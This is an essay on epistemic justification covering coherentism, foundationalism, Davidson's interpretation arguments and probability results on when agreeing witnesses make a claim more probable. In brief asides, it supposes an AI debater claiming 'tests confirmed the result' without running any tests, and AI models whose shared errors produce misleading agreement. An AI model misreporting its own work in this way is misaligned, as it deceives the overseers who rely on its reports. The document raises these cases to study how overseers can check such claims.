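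BonJour still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist part, but he later defended a form of foundationalism. On this view, having a visual experience of a green triangle means already being aware of that experience, without first forming a belief about it. Someone can then compare the description "green and triangular" with the experience and see whether it fits. This was his reply to the old objection that a sensation can't support a statement. A critic can still ask whether seeing that the description fits is a further judgment that needs its own justification.

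### Giving observations a head start

Other philosophers account for observation in different ways, and many of their theories have been described as weak foundationalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a theory is coherentist only if coherence can create justification where there was none, rather than just add to justification that beliefs already have. So we can test a theory by taking an observation report, setting aside every other belief, and seeing whether the report still has any support. BonJour's 1985 theory counts as coherentist by this test because he denied that spontaneous beliefs have any credibility of their own. He disagreed with Lewis on the same point about witnesses.

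Nicholas Rescher's 1973 theory starts with "truth-candidates", statements that have something in their favour but may be false. They often conflict. Suppose the candidates are "the bridge is closed", "lorries are crossing the bridge" and "no lorry can cross a closed bridge". They can't all be true, but any two can. Rescher's method is to find the largest consistent groups, which here are the three possible pairs, and then choose the most plausible one.

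Consistency therefore narrows the choice to three, and plausibility decides among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious connection between Rescher's notion of plausibility and coherence in the traditional sense. If the report about the lorries is more plausible simply because somebody saw them, it has support that doesn't come from other beliefs, and the theory is a kind of weak foundationalism. If it is more plausible because of other beliefs about how reliable eyewitnesses are, the theory is closer to BonJour's and has the same problem with invented reports.

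Keith Lehrer stayed closer to pure coherentism. In his 1990 version, a person is justified in accepting something if it coheres with her "acceptance system". This system begins with the statement that she accepts that there is a red book on the desk, rather than the statement that there is one. Lehrer pictured a critic who raises objections, such as that she is dreaming or that the light is deceptive. Her acceptance is justified if she can answer or neutralise every objection using other things she accepts.

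Moser argued that Lehrer's theory also fails to meet the isolation objection because, like every form of coherentism, it neglects experience. If we changed what a person sees but left everything she accepts the same, she could give the critic the same answers. For knowledge, Lehrer also required that her justification would survive the correction of her errors. That condition depends on the facts, but she can't tell from her acceptance system whether she has met it.

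Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gave observations an explicit advantage in his 1989 theory of explanatory coherence. Under its principle of data priority, statements that describe the results of observation are acceptable to some degree on their own. His computer model, ECHO, represents each statement as a unit in a network. Positive links join statements that help to explain one another, and negative links join those that conflict. The units for observations also receive activation from a special source. The program repeatedly adjusts all the units until the network settles, then accepts the statements whose units remain active.

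The network rejects an observation that conflicts with enough well-supported statements. That gives Thagard some reason to call the theory coherentist, but weak foundationalists also allow people to reject basic beliefs. By the test above, data priority makes the theory a version of their view. It is a useful version because it specifies how much initial support observations get and how coherence can overturn them. But someone has to decide which statements to enter as data, and an invented observation entered by a user receives the same advantage as a real one.

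### Haack's crossword

Haack thought the choice between foundationalism and coherentism was a mistake, and called her alternative "foundherentism". She compared a system of beliefs to a crossword, in which the clues represent experience and the entries represent beliefs. Whether an entry is reasonable depends on its clue and on the entries that cross it, which depend on their own clues and crossing entries. Entries can therefore support one another without a vicious circle. Without clues, anyone could fill an empty grid in many ways, which illustrates the problem with pure coherentism.

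In Haack's theory, how justified a belief is depends on how well the evidence supports it, how secure that evidence is independently of the belief, and how much of the relevant evidence it includes. The evidence must include some experience. To include experiences as evidence, Haack described them by their usual causes. For example, someone might be in the state a normal person would be in when looking at a rabbit three feet away in good light.

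BonJour asked how that description could become evidence for the person having the experience. She might not have the concept of a rabbit. If she believes the description applies to her, that belief seems to need justification too. Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, answered that the description only has to be true of her and she doesn't have to believe it. Someone without the concept of a rabbit poses no problem for this answer, since she won't believe there is a rabbit in front of her.

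This reply puts Haack's theory outside coherentism, because facts about a person's experience affect justification whether or not she has beliefs about them. It is less clear how far the theory is from weak foundationalism. BonJour thought that weak foundationalists could accept much of the crossword picture. Haack called this version of their view "feeble foundationalism" and said that it made no sense. On this view, experience gives some initial support to the belief that there is a dog in the room, and other beliefs only add to that support. But nobody could have that belief without many others about dogs and rooms. Haack argued that if those other beliefs can help to justify it later, it is arbitrary to exclude them at the start.

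BonJour wasn't convinced that non-basic beliefs add any support beyond what they pass on from basic beliefs. He also suspected that the question of which label fits the best theory might not be clearly defined. His suspicion seems right as far as contact with the world is concerned, since both theories require experience.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism argues that experience could be necessary for justification without being sufficient for any of it. Seeing the book would by itself give no support to the belief that there is a book, but without that experience the belief would not be justified, however well it fitted with the rest. A theory like this still passes the test for coherentism, since no report has any support when taken alone. But it gives up the claim that justification depends only on relations among beliefs, which exposed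 coherentism to the isolation objection.

### Poston's starting points

Ted Poston's *Reason and Explanation* (2014) is a more recent defence of coherentism, centred on explanation. In Poston's view, a person has justification for believing something if it belongs to an explanatory system that is good enough and better than any competing one. According to Syndicate's *Coherence and Justification*, a symposium on the book, Poston judges systems by how simple they are, how much they explain, and how little they disturb what the person already believes.

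Poston admits that coherence alone cannot make the data more probable unless they have some initial probability. He finds this starting point in belief rather than in the senses. Simply believing a claim, he holds, gives it a little merit, though only where there is no evidence for or against it. His examples are very general assumptions such as "memory is reliable" and "the future will resemble the past".

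This view looks like weak foundationalism by the test used for the other theories, because it gives these assumptions some merit that doesn't come from other beliefs. Poston replies that such an assumption can't by itself be a reason for other claims, so it is not a foundation. Even if he is right, merit that comes from being believed has no obvious connection with truth, since a person with different assumptions would get just as much of it.

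Thomas Dabay makes this objection in the symposium. He imagines a rival system that starts from assumptions such as "everything has a purpose", and argues that it could be just as coherent as Poston's. Once Poston knows about the rival, he seems to have three options. He can insist on his own assumptions without giving a reason, which is dogmatic. He can give a reason for preferring them, but then believing them was not enough. Or he can admit that he can't choose, which is scepticism. Poston could say that his system explains more, but Dabay doubts that anyone could show this without relying on one side's idea of a good explanation. Observations might help decide between the two systems, but only where the systems lead people to expect different things.

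### Two weather logs

The debate leaves an important distinction between a system that contains claims about observation and one whose contents depend on what was there to observe. Suppose two weather stations send in logs in which every entry begins "read from the barometer at noon". The keeper at the first station reads the barometer, while the keeper at the second makes up believable figures without looking at it. The logs might be identical by chance. Both contain claims about observation and the assurance that the barometer is reliable, so both meet the Observation Requirement on the reading that coherentists can accept.

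If the air pressure had been lower, the first log would have contained lower figures and the second would have been the same. Comparing the entries with one another can't reveal this difference. Asking each keeper to add "I really did read the barometer" wouldn't help, because both can write that.

The entries need more than some cause outside the keeper's head. If the needle has stuck, the first keeper faithfully records what the barometer shows, but the figures no longer depend on the pressure. BonJour's second and third premises give an inspector two things to check, whether this kind of reading is usually right and whether conditions were normal at the time. To check them, the inspector has to visit the station or consult a separate instrument, because the second keeper could make up the answers as easily as the figures.

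If a debater writes that "tests confirmed the result," the overseer has only that statement. To learn whether any tests were run, the overseer needs information that the debater does not control, such as the quotation checks in the story experiment.

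## Does having beliefs at all guarantee contact with the world?

Even the keeper who made up his barometer readings had many true beliefs, such as that he had a barometer and that air pressure goes up and down. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have beliefs at all unless most of them were true. BonJour had relied on a steady supply of observations to connect a coherent system with the world, but Davidson thought that having beliefs was enough to guarantee the connection.

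Davidson gave the essay as a talk in 1981 and published it in 1983. In *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, Brons (2016) reads the essay, despite its title, as a theory of justification, or perhaps not a coherence theory at all.

### A reason that isn't evidence

Davidson started from the claim that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Someone who believes there is a leaf in front of her might appeal to her awareness of a green sensation, but that awareness is "just another belief" (quoted in Ginsborg 2006, *Reasons for Belief*).

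If only beliefs can support beliefs, nobody can step outside all of her beliefs and compare them with the world. Davidson concluded that he needed a reason "that is not a form of evidence" for thinking most beliefs true (quoted in Sosa 2003, *Davidson's Epistemology*). He found that reason in what understanding another person requires.

### Understanding a stranger

Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker if she knew neither his language nor his beliefs. She can't tell what his sentences mean unless she knows what he believes, and vice versa.

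Ryan Simonelli describes a castaway who shows an islander a rabbit. The islander exclaims "Gavagai!", a word Simonelli takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If the castaway assumes that the islander believes what is in plain view, she can guess that the word means "rabbit". Without that assumption, the word could mean anything. She tests her guess on other occasions, and when it fails she either changes the translation or decides that the islander made a mistake.

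Davidson called the interpreter's starting assumption the principle of charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, it combines the idea that a speaker's beliefs mostly fit together with the idea that his simplest beliefs are about whatever causes them.

Charity leaves room for mistakes. If Sam reaches for a wax apple as he would for a real one, an interpreter should say that he believes it is an apple. But mistakes make sense only against a background of true beliefs. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and ‘omniscient’ interpreters*, imagines a man who has no idea what clouds or the sun are made of, but who knows that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, and that he can't hit either with a stone. If he denied all of this, and even that clouds appear in the sky, it would be hard to say that his beliefs were about clouds.

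This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that an interpreter must *consider* a speaker mostly right. Two people with the same false beliefs would find each other sensible. Barry Stroud, whose criticism Sosa discusses, therefore separated two claims. The weaker is that no interpreter could correctly interpret someone and find most of his beliefs false. The stronger is that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. Davidson wanted to establish the stronger claim, but the weaker one doesn't imply it.

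### The omniscient interpreter

In the 1970s, Davidson tried to close this gap by imagining an interpreter who makes no mistakes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There could be an omniscient interpreter, who uses the same method as any other interpreter.
2. An interpreter must agree with most of the beliefs she attributes to a person.
3. So the omniscient interpreter would agree with most of the person's beliefs.
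4. All of the omniscient interpreter's beliefs are true.
5. So most of the person's beliefs are true.

Nobody has a good way to count beliefs, so Reynolds takes "most" to mean broad agreement on many of the important topics.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that the argument shows only what would be true if such an interpreter existed. A world with one might be very different from ours, and people's beliefs might be mostly true there but mostly false here. Similarly, Jones might be healthy if he had a good doctor, but it doesn't follow that he is healthy.

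Reynolds repaired the argument by strengthening its first premise. He claimed that for any possible world there is another that differs only in what is needed for it to contain an omniscient interpreter and, perhaps, in what people think and mean. By the rest of the argument, most of Jones's beliefs are true in the second world. Jones's body, surroundings and history are the same in both worlds, so his beliefs should be nearly the same in both, and just as true.

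Kirk Ludwig's objection, which Edward (2026) reports in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson’s omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, is harder to answer. A sceptic can accept that interpreters must agree with the people they interpret, and conclude that an omniscient interpreter is impossible. If some people's beliefs were mostly false, a being with only true beliefs couldn't interpret them, so she wouldn't know what they believed and wouldn't be omniscient. The premise that an omniscient interpreter is possible therefore seems to assume that nobody's beliefs are mostly false, which is what Davidson wanted to prove.

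Davidson later withdrew the argument and said he regretted such "sorties into science fiction". He wrote that if the case can be made with an omniscient interpreter, "it can be made ...". *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) still defends the argument, and says it seems implausible because Davidson suggested that an omniscient being would use a fallible human's methods. But Davidson seems right that the interpreter adds little. She can work out what Jones believes from what causes his beliefs only if those causes settle what the beliefs are about, and if they do, Davidson can argue from that without her.

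### Two people and a rabbit

Davidson's later argument works this way. A child learns the word "fire" around fires, and the word comes to be about fires because fires normally prompt people to use it. The child may sometimes say "fire" when there is only a red lamp, but she couldn't be wrong every time, because then the word wouldn't mean "fire". Davidson accused sceptics of reasoning that since any belief might be false, all of them might be, which is like reasoning that since any child in a class could be shorter than the class average, all of them could be.

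But every belief has a long chain of causes. When a rabbit runs past, light bounces off it, enters the eye and sets off activity in the brain. Something has to determine that the resulting belief is about the rabbit rather than the light or the brain activity.

Davidson's answer was triangulation, named after the surveyor's method of locating a point from two known places. A child and her teacher both react to a rabbit, and each notices the other's reaction. Different light enters their eyes, but the same rabbit causes both reactions, so their words are about the rabbit. The teacher can also correct the child, which gives the child a standard for whether she uses the word "rabbit" correctly.

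Stroud objects, in Simonelli's summary, that the child and teacher must each *think* that the same rabbits cause the other's beliefs, but they can be wrong about the real causes as long as they are wrong together. Simonelli replies that people couldn't recognise one another as believers unless they could successfully point things out to one another. But people who were wrong together would also think they were pointing things out successfully, so this doesn't seem to answer Stroud.

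Stroud himself thought the weaker claim was enough to stop the sceptic. Nobody can consistently believe "it is raining, but I believe that it isn't", and he argued that nobody can consistently believe that her own beliefs are mostly false either. Sosa responds with the example of someone who writes down the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of them could have been greater than ten, but she could have written down one that was. Likewise, even if she can't consistently call any of her present beliefs false, she could have had mostly false beliefs.

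### A lifetime of illusion and a single night

Davidson's view has a surprising consequence for people who have always lived in an illusion. Reynolds imagines that aliens raise humans in empty space, using machines to stimulate their bodies exactly as life on Earth would. One woman eats food that isn't there and jumps out of the way of nonexistent cars. She seems to be wrong about almost everything.

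Reynolds argues that someone whose experiences are produced by machines would still have mostly true beliefs, because those beliefs developed in response to the machines. When she thinks that a car is coming, her thought is about whatever the machines do to produce that experience, and it is usually true. It also guides her well, since she will be hurt if she doesn't jump out of the way. Even if Reynolds is right, this is a modest kind of contact with the world, because someone who learns that her beliefs would be mostly true either on Earth or among the machines still doesn't know which of the two she is in.

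A recent illusion is a bigger problem. Sosa imagines someone whose brain fell under the control of malicious operators a few hours ago, while she slept. Her words still have the meanings they acquired during her life among ordinary things. When she wakes and believes that there is a kettle on the stove, she means a real kettle, and there isn't one. All her beliefs about what is in front of her could be false in this way. Yet she would still be right about what kettles are, where she went to school and many other things, so most of her beliefs could be true, as Davidson says.

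Sosa also doubts that people need a history of contact with things in order to think about them. Perhaps they need only a tendency to respond to fires as fires, which someone could in principle be born with. Davidson, by contrast, imagined lightning in a swamp creating an exact replica of him, and denied that this "Swampman" would have any thoughts, because it had never dealt with the world or with other people. If Sosa is right, someone could have the concept of fire without ever having encountered fire, and having beliefs would not guarantee past contact with what they are about.

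### Is it enough for the world to cause beliefs?

John McDowell agreed with Davidson that a bare sensation can't be a reason for a belief. But in *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that if experience only causes beliefs and never gives anyone a reason for them, thinking threatens to become "frictionless spinning in a void". This charge is more basic than the isolation objection, which is about whether people's beliefs are justified and assumes that they have beliefs. A belief that a box is square must be open to correction by how the box actually is. McDowell thought that Davidson couldn't explain how this is possible, and so couldn't explain how anyone has beliefs about the world at all. If McDowell is right, Davidson can't use the nature of belief to show that most beliefs are true.

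McDowell argued instead that experience already involves concepts. Someone who looks at the box sees *that* it is square, or at least it appears to her that it is, rather than just receiving a sensation. If asked why she believes it is square, she can sensibly answer that it looks square. McDowell therefore widened Davidson's principle to allow reasons that aren't themselves beliefs, as long as they involve concepts.

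Davidson argued in 1983 that if experiences could represent the world, they could also misrepresent it, so people would need a reason to trust them. In his reply to McDowell, which Sosa quotes, he still denied that the causes of a perceptual belief are reasons for it. But he said that many such beliefs are true, and that the explanation of why they are true also shows why people are justified in holding them. On this view, the world constrains thought by determining what thoughts are about.

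Ginsborg also doubts that experiences, as McDowell conceives them, can be reasons in Davidson's sense. If the freezer is open, that fact is a reason to think that the food will melt. Someone who wrongly believes that the freezer is open has a reason in a different sense, because her belief makes it rational for her to expect melted food. Davidson's claim was about this second sense. It gets some support from the fact that a straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Unlike a belief, the experience alone doesn't commit her to any view about the stick.

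Davidson's reply also changed his account of justification. He had once said that people could see that most of their basic beliefs were true by reflecting on what a belief is. He later called this a mistake because it seemed to imply that only people with the right philosophy have knowledge. On his revised view, people are justified because his account of belief is true, whether or not they have heard of it. Sosa points out that this resembles reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a generally reliable source. Like Haack's answer to BonJour, Davidson's revised view connects justification with the world through something other than relations among beliefs.

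### A verdict on one claim

If Davidson's argument succeeds, an overseer has good reason to think that most of her everyday beliefs are true and that she understands the ordinary words in a transcript. This would help her, but she couldn't tell from it whether a particular drug is safe.

If she has 10,000 beliefs and 9,900 of them are true, her belief about the drug could still be one of the other 100. She also can't give it a 99% chance of being true, because it wasn't picked at random from the 10,000. Davidson accepted that "any particular belief or set of beliefs" about the world may be false. His argument works best for beliefs like "that is a rabbit", which people learn to form in front of rabbits, but people need an overseer's help with questions that are much harder to settle.

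Sosa objects to giving each belief some trust until someone finds a reason against it, because this would support the astrologer's beliefs as well as the astronomer's and leave open how to tell which to reject. An overseer who took this approach to a dispute about the drug would equally support the person who believes the drug is safe and the person who believes it isn't.

A debater assigned an answer to defend may not believe it. Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, so she must already be able to tell when he is sincere. The sentence "tests confirmed the result" can deceive an overseer because she knows what tests are. Similarly, the keeper who invented his barometer readings could make them believable because he had many true beliefs about air pressure.

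## When does agreement make truth more probable?

Someone who distrusts each of several witnesses may still believe them when they all tell the same story. In 1946, C. I. Lewis explained why coherence matters using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". One such report may do little to confirm the story. But a false witness has a huge number of stories to choose from, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to choose the same one independently. Lewis compared this to drawing marbles from a very large lot and getting the only white one every time.

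Lewis set two conditions for agreement between witnesses to make their story more probable. First, the witnesses must not have worked out the story together. If agreement counted even when they had, he pointed out, unreliable witnesses could make their story more likely to be true by meeting to match their accounts. Second, each report must have some credibility of its own, meaning that it would raise the probability of its content even without the other reports.

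BonJour agreed with Lewis about independence, but he thought Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His theory of spontaneous beliefs depended on this. If he was right, an overseer could start with sources that are individually worthless and end up with good reason to believe them.

### Why worthless witnesses stay worthless

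Suppose that two witnesses say John was at the scene of a robbery. Let A be the statement that he was there, and let E1 and E2 be the statements that the first and second witnesses report A. All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If neither report has individual credibility, then

P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A).

The witnesses are conditionally independent if

P(E2 | E1 and A) = P(E2 | A), and
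P(E2 | E1 and not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).

In other words, once we know whether John was there, one report tells us nothing about whether the other witness will make the same report. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement adds nothing under these conditions:

1. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | E1) = P(A) × P(E1 | A) / P(E1). Since this equals P(A), P(E1 | A) must equal P(E1).
2. P(E1) is a weighted average of P(E1 | A) and P(E1 | not-A). Since it equals one of them, it equals the other too. The first witness is therefore just as likely to place John at the scene if he wasn't there as if he was. The same goes for the second witness.
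3. By conditional independence, P(E1 and E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A), and likewise for not-A.
4. By step 2, the two products are equal. So both witnesses are just as likely to place John at the scene if he wasn't there as if he was, and P(A | E1 and E2) = P(A).

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) extended the result to witnesses who say different things. Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two statements fit together well, but if neither report has any credibility on its own, hearing both does not change the probability that both are true.

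Conditionally independent reports can still be related. If Peter is somewhat reliable, his report makes it more likely that Robert is a criminal, which makes it more likely that Robert has a gun and that Helen will say so. As Olsson explains, this can happen even if Helen and Peter have never spoken, because the facts about Robert connect their reports.

### Five weak witnesses

Agreement can make a claim more probable if each witness has a little individual credibility. Suppose claim A has a probability of 0.1 before any witness reports. Each witness reports A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The odds on A start at 1 to 9, and each report doubles them because 0.6 is twice 0.3. After five agreeing reports, the odds are 32 to 9, which is a probability of 0.78. If the witnesses were equally likely to report A whether or not it was true, the probability would stay at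 0.1 however many of them agreed.

This answers BonJour's challenge to weak foundationalists, which appears in *Can Beliefs Be Justified through Coherence Alone?* He asked how coherence could magnify the credibility of beliefs if it isn't a source of justification. Repeatedly doubling the odds soon makes them large, but multiplying them by one never changes them.

The amount of initial credibility also matters. Lewis thought that if we know our memories have *some* credibility, their coherence could make them almost certain. Olsson objects that the final probability depends on how credible the reports were to begin with. Suppose the witnesses report A with probability 0.31 if it is true and 0.30 if it is false. Five agreeing reports raise the probability of A only from 0.1 to 0.12, and it would take 106 to reach 0.78. An overseer who knows only that her sources have some credibility can't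 tell whether five agreeing reports are enough.

### Liars who would choose different lies

BonJour's claim can still be true if the witnesses aren't conditionally independent. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. The witnesses are either all truthful, with probability 0.1, or all lying, in which case each picks independently among the nine wrong answers.

The first witness gives answer A. If the witnesses are truthful, A is correct, and if they are lying, it isn't. One report is no evidence either way, so the probability of A is still 0.1. Then the second witness also gives A. Truthful witnesses always agree, but two liars agree only one time in nine, so the agreement multiplies the odds on truthfulness by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, and the probability of A rises to 0.5. A third agreeing report multiplies the odds by nine again and raises the probability to 0.9.

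If the liars coordinate on a single wrong answer, they agree just as often as truthful witnesses do, and the probability stays at 0.1. Agreement among AI models that share the same errors could be equally misleading.

| Agreeing reports | Weak but credible witnesses | Worthless witnesses, conditionally independent | All truthful or all lying, liars choose separately | All truthful or all lying, liars coordinate |
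|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

When the liars choose separately, no report is credible alone, yet agreement makes A much more probable. Huemer's proof doesn't apply because the witnesses are either both truthful or both liars. If A is correct, the second witness has a 0.1 chance of giving it, but that chance rises to 1 once the first witness has given it, because both must then be truthful.

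Agreement can raise the probability of A even when a single report lowers it. If the probability that the witnesses are truthful is only 0.05, one report lowers the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.05, but three agreeing reports raise it to 0.81.

So BonJour was right that agreement can sometimes create credibility. But if there were no chance that the witnesses were truthful, their agreement wouldn't make their answer more probable. The calculation also assumes that liars would choose their answers separately. Both assumptions concern how the witnesses arrive at their answers, and an overseer can't learn this by comparing the answers. BonJour would need similar assumptions about spontaneous beliefs, and he could justify them only by appealing to the coherence of the system.

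### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer later decided that his proof hadn't refuted coherentism. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derived a general condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can confirm what they report by agreeing. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, which restates his 2011 paper on the subject, gives the condition as

P(E2 | E1 and A) > P(E2 | E1 and not-A).

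Once the first witness has reported A, the second witness's agreement makes A more probable only if the second is more likely to agree when A is true than when it is false. This rules out a second witness who copies the first. The liars who choose separately meet the condition, since the second agrees with probability 1 if A is true and 1/9 if A is false.

Huemer then noticed that if neither report is credible alone but the two together support A, then A also becomes more probable when *neither* witness reports it. In the ten-answer example, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.11. This makes some sense there, because two witnesses who give different answers must both be lying, which leaves only eight answers that could be correct. But coherentists presumably don't want to say in general that two witnesses support a claim by both failing to make it.

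Huemer's solution was to redefine what it means for a report to have no credibility alone. On the new definition, A keeps its original probability if one witness reports it and the other doesn't:

P(A | E1 and not-E2) = P(A | E2 and not-E1) = P(A).

The ten-answer example fails this test, since one witness giving A and the other giving something else would show that both are lying. But other examples pass. Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.1 and the witnesses behave as follows:

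| | Both report A | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| If A is false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Two reports raise the probability of A to 0.31, one report alone leaves it at 0.1, and the absence of both lowers it to 0.06. A coherentist would want agreement to work this way.

However, if we hear the first witness report A and haven't yet heard from the second, the probability of A is already 0.22. The first report will raise the probability of A in every example that passes Huemer's new test, because P(A | E1) is an average of the probability if the second witness agrees, which is higher than P(A), and the probability if the second doesn't, which equals P(A). So the first report has individual credibility in Lewis's sense. Huemer could reply that this credibility comes entirely from the prospect of agreement,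 but Lewis asked only that a report taken alone should raise the probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another defense of BonJour, by William Roche. Roche read BonJour as saying that a report has no credibility if it leaves its content as likely to be true as false. If A has a prior probability of 0.1, one such report raises it to 0.5, and a second, conditionally independent report of the same strength raises it to 0.9. Agreement can then make truth more probable, as BonJour said. But a witness who can raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.5 is very useful, and few people would say such a witness lacks credibility.

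### Measuring how well statements fit together

Statements from different witnesses can support one another without being identical, so philosophers have looked for a way to measure how well they fit together. Lewis's definition, which counts a set of statements as coherent if each becomes more probable given the rest, is too weak. Olsson describes a town where all students and nobody else like to party, all octogenarians and nobody else watch birds, and very few octogenarians are students. Four reports say, respectively, that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is an octogenarian and watches birds. Each becomes more probable given the other three, so the set meets Lewis's definition, even though the first two reports hardly fit with the last two.

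Two simple measures have shaped much of the debate. David Glass and Olsson each proposed measuring overlap, or how often the statements are all true in the cases where at least one of them is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B).

Tomoji Shogenji compared the probability that the statements are all true with what it would be if they had no bearing on one another:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)].

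Overlap runs from 0 to 1. Shogenji's measure has no upper limit, and a value of 1 means that two statements are unrelated. The measures can give quite different results. The table uses a case in which exactly one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime.

| Reports | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses say "Steve" | 1 | 10 |
| Three witnesses say "Steve" | 1 | 100 |
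| Two witnesses say "Steve, Martin or David" | 1 | 3.3 |
| One says "Steve, Martin or David", the other "Steve, John or James" | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Overlap gives every case of complete agreement the same score, while Shogenji's measure gives a higher score when more witnesses agree or when they agree on something more specific. Olsson later suggested that overlap shows how much witnesses agree and Shogenji's measure shows how striking their agreement is.

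Both measures have weaknesses. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, imagine one report that Mr A attended a party and another that Ms B did. They compare two versions of the case. In the first, both usually go to parties, but Ms B tends to avoid Mr A. In the second, neither goes out much, but Ms B enjoys Mr A's company. The reports fit together better in the second version, yet the overlap measure scores the first higher because both people are so likely to be there. Shogenji's measure ranks the two versions correctly. But it is calculated only for the set as a whole, so it can rate three statements as unrelated even when every pair is mutually supporting.

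Some philosophers have tried to solve this by averaging over all the ways of dividing a set into groups. According to Hartmann and Trpin, one such measure needs 28,501 calculations for ten statements and more than 1.7 billion for twenty. No judge could do these calculations for the statements in a long debate, even if she knew all the probabilities.

### The penguin

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that greater coherence can make a set of beliefs *less* likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has more of them, so there are more ways for at least one to be false.

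The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These statements fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. But all three statements can't be more likely to be true together than the first two alone. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence is not truth-conducive, meaning that more coherence doesn't always make truth more probable, even when other things are equal.

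Their argument leaves out that somebody has *reported* each statement. We should use all the relevant evidence to work out a probability, and Rick's report is evidence. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that a larger, more coherent set of reported statements can be more probable than the smaller set it extends.

Some numbers show how this works. Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals, each equally likely:

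- 10 are penguins.
- 2 are other flightless birds.
- 288 are birds that can fly.
- 700 are not birds and cannot fly.

Jane, Carl and Rick are conditionally independent, and each is ten times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.012, and the probability that it is a penguin is 0.010. Klein and Warfield were right about that comparison. But the probability that Jane and Carl are both right is 0.11 after they have spoken, and the probability that all three are right is 0.50 after Rick has spoken too. Shogenji's measure rises from 0.06 to 4.7 with Rick's statement. Overlap falls slightly. Adding a statement can never increase overlap, which many philosophers count as another reason to reject it as a measure of coherence.

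### Two impossibility theorems

This reply leaves open whether there is *any* measure on which more coherence always means a higher probability of truth. A fair test assumes that each report is credible and that the witnesses are conditionally independent, since coherence can't help if reports are worthless or witnesses copy one another. It also compares only witnesses who are equally reliable. Two theorems show that even under these favourable conditions, no such measure exists.

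The first comes from Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who published it in 2003. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, describe two sets of three statements. Let a0 be the probability that none of the statements is false, a1 the probability that exactly one is, and so on. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the probability if it is true. After all three reports, the probability that every statement is true is

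a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³).

Reliability is 1 − x, so a witness with reliability 0.9 is ten times as likely to make a true report as a false one, and one with reliability 0.5 is twice as likely.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, reliability 0.9 | All true after reports, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
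| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Which of the two sets ranks higher depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Very reliable witnesses are unlikely to make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one statement is false. That is less likely in the second set, so it ranks higher. Less reliable witnesses could easily make two mistakes, and the second set is much more likely than the first to contain exactly two false statements, so the first set ranks higher.

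Whichever of the two sets a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. Ranking them as equally coherent doesn't help, because their probabilities still differ. Prior probability can't explain the difference, because both sets were equally likely to be entirely true before anyone reported.

Olsson's 2005 theorem requires only two witnesses who say the same thing. It allows our confidence in the witnesses to change as we hear from them, and it applies to any measure that doesn't give every case of complete agreement the same score. For example, each witness might either know the answer or pick at random from a set of answers that includes the correct one. When two such witnesses agree, Shogenji's measure is 2 for a question with two equally likely answers and 10 for a question with ten.

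- If each witness has a 0.2 chance of knowing, the agreed answer has a probability of 0.69 with two options and 0.58 with ten.
- If each has a 0.5 chance of knowing, it has a probability of 0.90 with two options and 0.93 with ten.

With ten options, the agreed answer starts out less probable, but two witnesses who are guessing are also less likely to agree on it. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to know the answer. So a measure that rates agreement on ten options as more coherent is wrong for witnesses who rarely know the answer, and one that rates it as less coherent is wrong for witnesses who know it half the time.

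### Which assumption should go?

Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. Three symptoms that all point to one disease clearly fit together better than three that rarely occur together. But when some statements in a set support one another and others conflict, there may be no answer. If we can't rank the two sets in their example, the example doesn't show that a more coherent set can be less probable. This seems reasonable, but it means that we often can't use coherence to choose between two sets.

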